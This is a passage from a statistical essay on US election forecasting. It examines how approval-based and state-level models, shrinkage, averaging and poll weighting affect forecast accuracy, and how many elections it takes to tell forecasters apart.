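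Lauderdale and Linzer's own model forecasts each state's vote from state and national predictors and allows for all three sources. It is Bayesian, so it uses a range of probable values for each coefficient instead of a single best estimate. They applied it to the elections from 1952 to 2012. They concluded that, with predictors of typical strength, a 95 percent prediction interval should extend about 7 points either way for the national vote and about 10 points either way for a single state.

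The June approval line, with an interval of 6.6 to 7.3 points either way, roughly meets that standard, but the interval of 2 points either way that Algara and colleagues published for 2024 does not. With an interval of 7 points either way, a forecast rules out a popular-vote defeat only if it gives a party at least 57 percent of the two-party vote. A party has won that much in only four of the 20 elections since 1948, most recently in 1984.

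*How Model Choice Obscures Forecast Uncertainty* (Rametta and Hare, 2026) measures how much the choice of model changes a forecast, using Senate elections. Rametta and Hare built 120 plausible models that differed in the size of the incumbency advantage, the weight on each state's partisan lean, and how strongly national conditions affect individual races. 117 of the models predicted past elections about equally well. For 2026, the Democrats' chance of controlling the Senate was 50.6 percent in the reference model and ranged from 43.2 to 57.6 percent across the 117. Rametta and Hare recommend publishing that range next to the usual prediction interval.

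The Senate elections from 2010 to 2024 include hundreds of races, from which forecasters can learn a lot about incumbents and state partisanship. They can learn less about national conditions, such as the president's approval rating, because those conditions are the same for every race in a given year. To estimate how much they matter, forecasters have to compare years, and there are only eight.

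The 117 models differ fairly little in the number of seats they predict. The reference model's 90 percent interval runs from 45 to 56 Democratic seats. If the forecasts are normally distributed with an interval of that width, a change of only about 1.2 expected seats moves the probability from 43.2 to 57.6 percent. But the models all belong to one family, and published presidential models differ much more. The four approval-based forecasts of Harris's vote share ran from 47.2 to 52.4 percent. If each has an error with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the lowest forecast implies a 19 percent chance of her winning the popular vote, and the highest implies a 77 percent chance.

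### Has polarization changed the relationship?

The calculations so far treat the 1948 and 2024 elections as draws from the same process. *Issues in Presidential Election Forecasting* (Campbell 2014) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. From 1948 to 1984, a party's share of the two-party vote ranged from about 38 to 62 percent. In the seven elections after 1984, no candidate reached 55 percent. The standard deviation of the vote fell from 6.8 points to 3.1 between the two periods.

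Splitting the June approval data at the same place gives ten elections on each side.

| | 1948–1984 | 1988–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of approval (%) | 31 to 74 | 28 to 55 |
| Standard deviation of approval | 15.3 | 8.4 |
| Standard deviation of vote share | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Slope | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 95% range for slope | 0.14 to 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| R² | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Residual standard deviation | 4.1 | 1.9 |

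Approval and vote shares have both varied less since 1984. Approval has varied less because very high ratings have disappeared. No June rating since 1984 has been higher than the 55 percent of 2000, while Eisenhower and Johnson both had more than 70. Low ratings still occur, and George W. Bush's 28 percent in 2008 is the lowest in either period.

If the slope and residuals had stayed as they were before 1988, the narrower range of approval alone would have reduced the standard deviation of the vote from 6.5 points to 4.8. The flatter slope reduces it by at most another 0.4 points. Most of the remaining drop, to 2.9, comes from smaller residuals.

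The evidence for a flatter slope is weak. The difference of 0.08 is about two-thirds of its standard error. Without Eisenhower's and Johnson's exceptional ratings, the early slope rises to 0.47 and the difference grows to 0.20, but the standard error also grows, and the difference could still easily be due to chance. Errors in measuring approval could also produce most of the original 0.08 difference, because they flatten a slope more when true approval varies less. If those errors have a standard deviation of 4 points in both periods, an unchanged true relationship would give estimated slopes of 0.35 and 0.29.

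In Abramowitz's 2012 equations, adding a polarization term barely changed the approval coefficient, from 0.107 to 0.105, which suggests that the relationship between approval and vote share is stable. But the bonus for a first-term president fell by more than half for elections since 1996, from 5.2 points to about 2.5.

Campbell predicted this kind of difference between predictors. The partisanship that limits how far votes can swing also limits how far approval can swing, so a model based on approval adjusts to polarization without a special term. Economic growth has no such limit, and a boom can measure as large as ever even if fewer voters now change sides because of it. The usual solution is to let each coefficient differ between periods, but Campbell considers that unworkable with so few elections. The Time for Change model would need eight coefficients instead of four.

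Future elections won't settle whether the approval slope has changed by something like 0.08. They can narrow the range for the modern slope, but the set of elections from 1948 to 1984 is fixed, so the early slope will always be uncertain by about 0.20 either way.

The best-supported change is the fall in the residual standard deviation from 4.1 points to 1.9. It just passes a 5 percent significance test, although anyone choosing where to split the data already knew that the landslides came before 1988. A forecaster who believes in the change would fit the line to the last ten elections and report an interval of about 4.6 points either way at average approval, while one who doesn't would use all 20 and report 6.6. Another landslide would be strong evidence against the first forecaster's view, and large swings still happen, at least at midterms, as in 2026.

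Closer elections also make it harder to recognize a good model. Campbell notes that a bad model's forecasts tend toward the average vote share of the president's party, which was 52.0 percent from 1948 to 2012. When elections are close, that average is never far wrong. A good model fitted to elections that included landslides may predict margins that no longer occur. This helps explain why always guessing 50 percent has done so well against published forecasts since 1992.

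### How long it takes to compare two forecasters

The two forecasters discussed earlier have errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, which give 95 percent intervals of roughly 6 and 8 points either way. That difference is large enough to matter. How many elections would it take to establish which forecaster is better?

Assume that the errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve. After n elections, the logarithm of each forecaster's estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 1/√(2n), so the difference between the two logarithms has a standard error of 1/√n. The true difference is ln(4/3), or 0.288. For an 80 percent chance of passing a 5 percent significance test, it has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

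n = (2.8 / 0.288)² ≈ 95

A small-sample correction raises the number of elections needed to detect the difference to 96, which would take 384 years. After 20 elections, the chance of detecting it is about one in four.

Forecasters who use similar data tend to miss in the same direction, so comparing them takes fewer elections. When both are four points too high, the shared part of the error doesn't show who is better, and a paired test can remove it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, about 39 elections are enough, but those would still take more than 150 years.

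Very bad forecasts are much easier to spot. A forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points would stand out from one with a standard deviation of 3 after six or seven elections. Telling competent forecasters apart takes much longer, and most of the approval models are competent.

By the same reasoning, the records of Abramowitz and of Lewis-Beck and his coauthors show very little about whose forecasts are more accurate. If the errors are independent, the 95 percent range for Lewis-Beck's true average error runs from a little over half of Abramowitz's to almost three times it.

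A single large miss is hard to interpret as well. After the 2000 election, Lewis-Beck and Tien (2002) asked in *Modeling the Future* whether an error of 6.7 points invalidated their model. They were "hesitant to say so", since the model had forecast 1996 almost exactly. If their forecast errors have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, an error that large should happen about once in 20 or 30 elections. The 2000 error could be that rare miss, or a sign that the true standard deviation is larger.

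### Testing probabilities and winners

Many forecasts give a candidate's chance of winning instead of a vote share, and these are even harder to test. A candidate with a 75 percent chance should lose one time in four, so one upset can't show whether the forecast was good. Volkening (2022) points out in *A primer on data-driven modeling of complex social systems* that people may still call the model wrong when such a candidate loses.

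Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take for a forecaster who calls each winner correctly with a fixed probability to pull ahead of a pundit who flips a coin. They assumed that elections are independent and that the forecaster's skill never changes, which makes each election as informative as possible. One of their cases is a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time, because FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly. After one election, that forecaster is ahead of the pundit with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percent, behind with probability 12.5 percent, and otherwise tied. The table shows how long it takes until the forecaster has a 95 percent chance of being ahead.

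| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

In the leave-one-out test, the June approval line correctly predicts the popular-vote winner in 17 of 20 elections (85 percent). If these counted as advance forecasts, 20 elections would be more than enough to show that the line does better than a coin toss. But a coin toss is a low bar, and several of the 17 elections were landslides.

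Grimmer and colleagues next gave one candidate a true 89 percent chance in every election, matching FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A perfect forecaster always says 89 percent, and rivals always give a lower figure. One way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. On this measure, the perfect forecaster needs 28 years to reliably beat a rival who says 50 percent, 204 years for one who says 75, and 2,588 years for one who says 85.

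The last figure follows from simple arithmetic. A forecaster who gives the favorite an 89 percent chance has a lower squared error than one who says 85 percent only if the favorite has won more than 87 percent of the time so far, because 87 is the midpoint between the two forecasts. The true rate is 89 percent, and the observed rate after n elections has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 / n). The observed rate has a 95 percent chance of being above 87 percent when n is about 660, close to the 647 from their exact calculation.

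Each presidential election also produces 51 results, one for every state and the District of Columbia, which might seem to solve the problem. Grimmer and colleagues show why it doesn't. Let N be the number of states, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single call (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and ρ the correlation between calls in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

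σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. If ρ is 0.5, calls in 51 states contain as much information as two independent calls. If ρ is 0.2, they contain the equivalent of between four and five.

They then treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, drew complete election maps from it for 4,000 simulated years, and scored four other forecasts against it. Using state-level Brier scores, it took 14 elections to distinguish the 2020 model from FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast and 22 to distinguish it from a forecast based on the PredictIt betting market. Using absolute error in electoral votes, it took 39 elections to distinguish it from the 2016 forecast and more than 1,000 to distinguish it from The Economist's.

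These simulations replay a single election, so the forecasters disagree by the same amount every time. In real life they disagree much more in some years than in others, and a year like 2020, when approval-based and economic models predicted very different results, can provide more evidence about which forecaster is better than several ordinary years. But Grimmer and colleagues, who held conditions constant, stress that it will take longer to find the better method if different methods work better in different periods.

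The approval models forecast vote shares, which makes them easier to test than models that forecast only winners. Since 1948 the vote share has varied with a standard deviation of 5.1 points around an average slightly above 50 percent. If the average were exactly 50, a forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points would call about 80 percent of winners, and one whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 points would call about 71 percent. Telling the two apart by counting correct calls would take nearly 400 elections, four times as many as comparing their errors in vote share.

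Even vote shares do not yet show whether structural or poll-based forecasts are more accurate. Grimmer and colleagues averaged the structural forecasts for each election from 2008 to 2020 and found an average error of 1.0 point, compared with 0.9 for the poll-based ones. This is impressive because structural forecasters made their predictions weeks or months earlier. But the result covers only four elections, and averaging 10 to 16 models in each partly cancelled their individual errors.

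### Models fixed in advance

Forecasters can reasonably reply to much of this that a model with a few predictors, chosen for theoretical reasons and then left unchanged, gives its author little opportunity to search for a good fit. Campbell lists qualities besides accuracy that should make a model more credible, including published data and methods, simple and logical predictors, a record over several elections without revision, and agreement with research on why people vote as they do. Campbell thinks readers have a right to be wary of models that are frequently "new and improved".

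*Forecasting Japanese Elections* (Kato, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with equally little data. Kato and colleagues applied machine-learning methods that can find curved relationships to 20 elections. To avoid what they call "fishing expeditions", they used only the three predictors in an earlier model by Lewis-Beck and Tien, which were economic growth, the cabinet's approval rating and the number of days since the last election. They also kept the 2009 election, an obvious outlier, because the earlier model had included it, even though dropping it would have made their own methods look better. Their forecasts were moderately more accurate than the earlier model's. Choosing among machine-learning methods is still a search, but a narrower one than choosing among dozens of predictors as well.

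The reply works best for the simplest models. Fitting the June approval line from 1948, 1952 or 1956 onward gives slopes of 0.336, 0.344 and 0.334, so picking a favorable starting year would make little difference. The line also requires no choice of growth measure and no adjustment for the pandemic recession.

However, fixing a model in advance doesn't make it accurate. Campbell reports that six of the seven models that forecasters used in 2000 were essentially unchanged since 1996, and their errors were still large. But the test was fair, because the forecasters couldn't have adjusted those models to suit the result. A fixed model also can't respond if voters change. With his 2012 adjustment, Abramowitz tried to account for the real possibility that they had. Without it, he would have been assuming that polarization didn't matter.

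Few forecasters have kept a model unchanged for long. Ray Fair's equation went through several revisions in more than 40 years, according to PollyVote, and Abramowitz's forecasts of 2012, 2016 and 2020 used three different sets of predictors. Even a model published in 1988 and never changed would have only ten advance forecasts by now. If the errors of those ten had a standard deviation of 3 points, the model's true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.3 points.

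## Adding states, prior assumptions and polls

A model that produces ten advance forecasts in almost forty years is hard to judge, so forecasters have looked for more information in past elections. Predicting each state separately gives 51 results per election instead of one. Other methods use prior assumptions to constrain uncertain coefficients, average several forecasts, or rely more on polls of voting intention as election day approaches.

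### Estimating approval in every state

National polls interview too few people in a small state to measure approval there. *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election* (Enns, Colner and colleagues, 2024) used 10,510 respondents for 2024. If the sample matched the population, about 18 of them lived in Wyoming, which gives a margin of error of about 23 points for that state.

Their model avoids this problem by using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The data come from 89 surveys of 111,178 respondents in total, conducted in June and July of election years since 1980.

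First, the regression estimates how likely people are to approve of the president, given their age, education, race, sex, state and region. The original version has four age groups, four levels of education, three racial categories and two sexes, which makes 96 types of person in each state. "Multilevel" means that a state's own respondents count for more when there are many of them. When there are few, as in Wyoming, the estimate stays close to the model's prediction for similar people in the same region.

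Poststratification then weights each type by its share of the state's population in census data. Suppose a state has only two types, graduates (40 percent of the population) and everyone else (60 percent). If 55 percent of graduates and 30 percent of the others approve, approval in the state is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30, or 40 percent. A survey that reached equal numbers of each would have given 42.5 percent without this weighting. MRP is weakest in a small state whose residents think differently from similar people elsewhere, because there is little data from that state to reveal the difference.

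For the economy, Enns and colleagues use the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's index for each state, which combines employment, working hours in manufacturing, unemployment, and earnings after inflation. They average its monthly growth over the presidential term through June, giving recent months more weight, and choose the weighting that best fits earlier elections. The index begins in 1979, so the model's first election is 1980.

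The equation predicts the Democratic share of the two-party vote in each state. Each point of presidential approval adds 0.33 points to that share if the president is a Democrat and subtracts 0.33 if the president is a Republican. The state's previous result matters most. In 2020 Joe Biden won 40.2 percent in Nebraska, 12.1 points below his national share, and the equation carries over 82 percent of that gap. Nebraska starts 9.9 points below the constant of 49.4, at 39.5 percent, before any adjustment for approval or the economy. Nebraska also awards some electoral votes by congressional district. The model adds 13.1 points in the second district, which was that much more Democratic than the state in 2020.

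### The state model's record

In July 2020, 104 days before the election, *Forecasting the 2020 Electoral College Winner* (Enns and Lagodny) gave Biden 54.5 percent of the two-party vote, 290 electoral votes and about a 6-in-10 chance of winning. Biden won 306 electoral votes, 16 more than forecast, because he carried Georgia, the only state the model got wrong.

Its national forecast was less accurate. Biden won 52.3 percent, so the error was 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the June approval line. The model predicted the differences between states better than the national swing.

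One hundred days before the 2024 election, Enns and colleagues forecast that Donald Trump would win 50.3 percent of the two-party vote. They gave him a 73 percent chance of victory and 312 electoral votes if he won every state leaning his way. Trump won 50.7 percent and 312 electoral votes. Verasight (2025), the survey firm that Enns co-founded, notes that the forecast got every electoral vote right. The paper came out three weeks before the vote, according to a Guardian report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Victory Not a Mandate for Radical Change* (2024). According to UC Davis' *PhD alumni Carlos Algara's and Jonathan Colner's models correctly forecast Trump*, only one other team in the *PS* issue forecast that Trump would win both the popular and the electoral vote.

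The model called every state correctly, including ten that it put within 2.5 points of an even split. This was easier than it sounds because errors in different states are related. A forecast that is nearly right about the national vote, as this one was, tends to get most of the close states right together. If the errors were independent and the model had a 65 percent chance of calling each close state correctly, it would get all ten right about once in 75 elections.

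Most states are also easy to call. Assuming that each state will vote as it did four years earlier gives the right winner in 88 percent of cases from 2000 to 2020. When Enns and colleagues fit their model only to earlier elections, it is right in 95 percent of cases over the same period, with an average error of 2.8 points of vote share. That means about 15 wrong calls out of 306 instead of 36, though most of the model's accuracy comes from knowing how the states voted last time. The model does worse in elections before 2000. In 1992, for example, it underestimates Bill Clinton in Arkansas by 16 points.

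It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from measuring approval state by state. Hummel and Rothschild's *Fundamental Models for Forecasting Elections* used the national approval rating for every state, yet its errors were about a point smaller than those of an earlier state model that included polls. Its average error was a little under 4 points, compared with 3.4 for Enns and colleagues since 1984, but the two figures cover different elections and come from different tests.

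The 2024 forecast also depended on a new adjustment for Kamala Harris. Enns and colleagues compared the net approval of the president and the vice president in the same surveys and added the difference to the president's rating in each state. They had decided to use the adjustment only if it improved the forecasts for George H. W. Bush in 1988 and Al Gore in 2000. It did, reducing the number of states forecast wrongly from eight to seven in 1988 and from ten to six in 2000. Setting the rule first was good practice, but two elections are a small test. The adjustment mattered a lot, because the model put Biden's chance of winning at less than 1 in 10 had he stayed in the race and Harris's at more than 1 in 4.

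A rival model in the same journal issue used much the same election results but gave a very different forecast for Biden. It also covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia since 1980, and its predictors include unemployment, approval, past votes and the challenger's primary results. The fuller version forecast 197 electoral votes for Harris, who won 226, and 322 for Biden if he had stayed in the race. A simpler version gave Biden only 206. Both versions assume that approval affects a successor's vote less than a sitting president's. In the fuller version the effect on a successor is about half as large, as it is in the two separate June lines, but even with 561 state results the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. The fuller version also has a weaker record. It gets 32 states wrong from 2000 to 2020, barely fewer than the 36 that would be wrong if one assumed no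 change.

### Why 561 results are not 561 elections

Enns and colleagues report an approval coefficient of 0.33, with a standard error of 0.02. The June line has almost the same slope, 0.336, but its standard error is 0.06. The state model looks three times as precise because it uses 561 results, 51 from each of 11 elections. But those results are not independent, so the model is less precise than its standard error implies. A party that does better than expected in Michigan, for example, usually does so in Wisconsin as well.

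Suppose each state's residual has a national part, which is the same everywhere in a given election, and a local part. The correlation between two states, ρ, is then the national part's share of the total variance. With n elections and m states, the number of independent results that would measure a shared national effect equally well is

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten elections in 50 states, with a correlation of 0.5 between states in the same election, give the equivalent of about 20 independent observations (500 / 25.5). A correlation of 0.2 gives 46, and one of 0.8 gives 12. Adding states hardly helps, as was also the case when Grimmer and colleagues tested forecasts on state results, because the total cannot exceed n/ρ, where n is the number of elections and ρ is the correlation.

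Even the figure of 20 overstates the benefit of adding states, because it refers to 20 single-state results, each with its own local noise. A national vote share averages out most of that noise, so ten national vote shares provide as much information about the national effect as all 500 state results. The state model also covers nine fewer elections than the June line, because the index of state economies starts in 1979.

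If its approval coefficient depended entirely on changes from one election to the next, a correlation of 0.5 would multiply the standard error by √26, from 0.02 to about 0.10. The true standard error is probably between those values, because approval also varies among states within each election.

Masket (2019) shows what comparisons within a single election can do. Barack Obama's approval by state in 2011 accounts for 86 percent of the variation in his 2012 vote. Adding his 2008 vote raises R² to 0.96 and gives

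vote share = −9.07 + 0.83 × previous vote share + 0.34 × state approval rating

The R² of 0.86 a year before the election measures how closely Obama's approval tracked his vote across states, so it is not comparable with the June line's 0.66. Obama was popular in Democratic states, which also voted for him. If his 2012 vote had been five points lower in every state, the intercept would have been −14.07, but both R² values would not have changed. The equation therefore provides no evidence about why a president's national vote rises or falls. Masket used the equation to sketch a map for Trump in 2020, but warned that Trump's approval might not predict votes in the same way.

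The correlation makes differences between states easier to estimate, because the national part of the error cancels when comparing two states in the same year. State data can therefore measure local effects that national data can't. Enns and colleagues estimate that a presidential candidate gains 2.5 points in their home state, with a standard error of 0.8, and that a running mate adds 1.9 points in theirs. Comparing states doesn't help to estimate the national effect of approval. Hummel and Rothschild find that approval matters only a quarter to a third as much in elections for senator and governor as in presidential ones. Since they use one national rating per election, the precision of that comparison depends on the number of election years, not the number of states voting in each.

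Forecasts that ignore the correlation between state errors are overconfident about the Electoral College. If errors in 50 states were independent, they would largely cancel, and a candidate with a small national lead would look almost certain to win. Forecasters now build in some correlation, but it is hard to judge how much to include. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) examines simulations in which Trump won Pennsylvania 13 percent of the time. In the few where he won New Jersey, a far more Democratic state, he won Pennsylvania only 39 percent of the time, when he should have won it nearly every time.

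House forecasts have the same problem with 435 districts. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023) report in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once* that events that should happen once in 10,000 elections under standard models of congressional elections happen almost every year. Their model includes a national error that all districts share, and it makes extreme results more likely than a bell curve does. They used it for 2026 in *ElectIt*.

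The district model that Enns and colleagues published for 2026 correctly predicts the winner of 96 percent of seats since 1996, using data from at least 100 days before each election. Its predictors include past votes, campaign donations, expert ratings and polls of voting intention for Congress, but not presidential approval. It still gets about 17 seats wrong per election, and most districts are as easy to predict as most states. Even in 2026, when Republicans lost at least 45 seats, the great majority of districts stayed with the same party.

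### Shrinking uncertain coefficients

With few elections, a coefficient can be large by luck. Shrinkage deals with this by moving each estimate part of the way toward a value chosen in advance, usually zero. In Bayesian terms, the forecaster starts with a prior, which is a statement of how large the effect is likely to be before seeing the data. If the prior is centered on zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has standard error s, then

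shrunken estimate = estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The first-term bonus in the simple model with June approval is 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.4. A forecaster who thinks such effects are typically about 2 points in either direction sets τ to 2. The multiplier is then 4 / (4 + 1.96), or 0.67, which shrinks the bonus to 1.5 points. The approval slope, estimated at 0.336 with a standard error of 0.057, shrinks only to 0.324 with a τ of 0.3.

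The prior matters because the data are weak. If τ is 1 instead of 2, the first-term bonus falls to 0.8. Shrinkage still relies on the forecaster's judgment, but expresses it as a number that others can see and change.

Abramowitz's forecasts show roughly what this would have done. Shrinking the 4.4-point bonus in the Time for Change model by a third lowers the forecast for a first-term party by about 0.7 points and raises the other forecasts by about as much, since the equation still has to match the average result. That would have reduced the errors in 2004, 2016 and 2024. In 2000 it would have raised the forecast for Gore, which was already too high. Four elections chosen in hindsight are weak evidence, though the overall result is in the expected direction.

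Morris (2020), in *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, describes how The Economist used a version of shrinkage called the elastic net for its 2020 presidential forecast. Instead of the squared residuals alone, the elastic net minimizes

squared residuals + λ₁ × Σ|b| + λ₂ × Σb²

where the b's are the coefficients, usually after putting all predictors on the same scale. The first penalty, called the lasso, takes a similar amount off every coefficient and sets small ones to exactly zero. The second, called ridge, shrinks them all by a similar proportion. The table shows the effect on three uncorrelated predictors, with penalties that subtract 0.5 and multiply by 0.8. The first two estimates are roughly those for June approval and the first-term bonus, in points of vote share per standard deviation of the predictor. The third is a useless predictor that happened to fit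 a little.

| Predictor | Least squares | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| First term | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Useless predictor | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Economist chose the size of the penalties with leave-one-out tests, keeping the setting whose predictions had the smallest errors. This stops a forecaster from picking a penalty because they like its forecast for the current race.

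The equation used approval and an index of eight economic measures for the elections from 1948 to 2016. It multiplied the index by the share of swing voters, so that the economy would count for less when there were fewer of them. This avoids Campbell's objection that letting every coefficient differ between periods requires too many elections, but it assumes exactly how polarization works.

In leave-one-out tests, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.6 points of vote share, compared with about 3.3 for the June approval line over the same 18 elections. As with other leave-one-out figures, some of the improvement may come from hindsight, and here the same tests were also used to choose the penalties.

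An elastic net can also produce an answer when there are more predictors than elections, a case where least squares has no single solution. *Blog Post 3* (2024), from a student's election forecasting course, fits an elastic net to 18 elections with more than 18 predictors, mostly polling margins from different weeks. The model sets most of the coefficients to zero, particularly those for early polls. But with so few elections, a slightly different sample could lead it to keep a different set of predictors.

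No published record isolates the effect of shrinkage on advance forecasts. The Economist combined its equation with polls before publishing anything, so the accuracy of its 2020 forecast reflects both.

### Averaging several forecasts

Averaging the forecasts avoids having to choose one specification. The error of the average is never larger than the average size of the individual errors, and it is smaller whenever some forecasts are too high and others too low. In 2024 the four approval-based forecasts of Harris's vote missed by 1.2 to 3.1 points, while their average, 49.8 percent, missed by 0.5 points.

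The benefit is limited by how much the forecasts have in common. If k forecasts each have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

As with states, correlated errors limit how much averaging forecasts can help. If each forecast has a typical error (σ) of 3.2 points and the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging four forecasts reduces the typical error to 2.5 points, averaging ten reduces it to 2.4, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 2.3. A fifth model that uses approval and growth therefore adds little, and one that uses different information adds more even if it is somewhat less accurate. In 2000 every published forecast of Gore's vote was at least 2.5 points too high, so any average of them was too.

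Averaging has better support from real forecasts than shrinkage does. The averages of the structural forecasts for 2016 and 2020 were each within half a point of the result, although several individual forecasts missed badly. One project has combined polls, models, expert surveys and other methods since 2004. Over the last 100 days before each election from 2004 to 2020, its average missed the two-party vote by 0.8 points. In October 2024 it gave Harris 50.8 percent, which was 1.5 points too high and wrongly had her winning a majority of the two-party vote.

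In *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2021) compared daily probabilities from The Economist's model with prices on the betting market PredictIt, and tested the two in combination. They covered 13 competitive states over 216 days of the 2020 campaign. The market did better in the spring and the model did better from September. Across the whole period their Brier scores, for which lower is better, were almost equal, at 0.154 for the market and 0.152 for the model. The simple average of the two forecasts scored 0.150 and beat both on each of the last 26 days.

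It did better because the model and the market were wrong about different states. The model gave Biden too high a chance in Florida and North Carolina, and the market gave him too low a chance in Minnesota and New Hampshire. The improvement is small, though, and the 2,800 or so daily forecasts concern only 13 outcomes of a single election. Sethi and colleagues note that the model gave Biden a 97 percent chance in Wisconsin, where fewer than 21,000 votes decided the result. A different outcome there would have changed the scores considerably.

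### Giving way to the polls

Early polls of voting intention are poor forecasts. Hummel and Rothschild cite research in which betting markets missed the popular vote by more than 5 points on average five months before recent elections, and polls did even worse. The final Gallup poll missed by 2.1 points. An approval forecast made in June does not change as the polls improve, so it should get a lot of weight in June and little by November.

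If two forecasts have independent errors, the most accurate combination weights each by the inverse of its error variance. With standard deviations of σₐ for the approval forecast and σₚ for the polls, the weight on approval is

w = σₚ² / (σₐ² + σₚ²)

For the June line, σₐ is about 3.2 points, which already includes the uncertainty from changes in approval after June. For the polls, we assume a standard deviation of 1.1 points on election eve, in line with the average error of 0.9 points for recent poll-based forecasts. We also assume that public opinion drifts by about half a point a day in a random direction. After 150 days of drift, the typical error is 6.2 points, which is consistent with the poor record of early polls. The table combines an approval forecast of 48.6 percent for the president's party with a poll average of 52 percent.

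| Days before the election | Typical poll error (points) | Weight on approval | Combined forecast (%) | Typical combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6.2 | 79% | 49.3 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 61% | 49.9 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 2.2 | 32% | 50.9 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 11% | 51.6 | 1.0 |

The combined forecast is more accurate than either source alone throughout, but it helps most in late summer, when the two sources are similarly accurate. On election eve, its error is less than a tenth of a point smaller than that of the polls.

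Early in a modern campaign, polls may deserve more weight than this. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) describes campaign polls as more stable than ever. If opinion now drifts by only 0.2 points a day, the weight on approval 150 days before the election falls from 79 percent to 41 percent. A forecaster has to estimate that drift from a handful of recent elections, so the shortage of data is a problem here too.

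Linzer (2013), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, automated this transition by using the structural forecast as a prior for the election-day result and updating it with state polls during the campaign. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, used the same approach for The Economist's forecast. Their model treats opinion in each state as a random walk backward from election day, so a June poll is less informative about the November result than an October poll. Because many states have few polls, the model also uses polls from each state to adjust its estimates for others, especially those with similar voters and voting histories.

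The Economist's prior used each day's latest approval and economic figures as though they would still hold in November, a weakness that the June line avoids. Gelman and colleagues, who include two of the model's builders, expected that a version allowing for later changes would have given Biden a lower chance of winning in the early months.

Small differences in the weights can change the stated chance of winning by several percentage points. On September 1, 2020, the model forecast 54 percent of the two-party vote for Biden, who needed about 51.7 percent to win the Electoral College. With a standard deviation of 2 points, his chance of winning was 87.5 percent. If the forecast had been half a point lower, his chance would have been 81.6 percent. When the approval forecast and the poll average are 3.4 points apart, as in the table, changing the weight on approval from 61 to 46 percent shifts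 the forecast by half a point.

The formula for the weights also assumes that the errors in approval forecasts and polls are independent. They may be correlated, because both methods depend on who answers surveys. For 2020, Enns and colleagues compared their July forecast with the American National Election Study, an academic survey that interviewed 8,280 people between August and the eve of the election. Both gave Biden 54.5 percent, which was 2.2 points too high. That may be a coincidence, but if the correlation between the two kinds of error is above 0.34, the best weight for the June forecast on election eve is zero or less.

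Adding polls to a structural forecast has helped more in some elections than in others. In 2024 most polls showed Harris ahead in the popular vote, according to Verasight, so adding them to the state model of Enns and colleagues would probably have made it less accurate. In 2026 FiftyPlusOne combined polls, structural predictors and expert ratings in one model, but its August forecast underestimated the Democrats' total by at least 30 seats. Masket's three-predictor equation, published in May, used no polls of voting intention and was almost exact.
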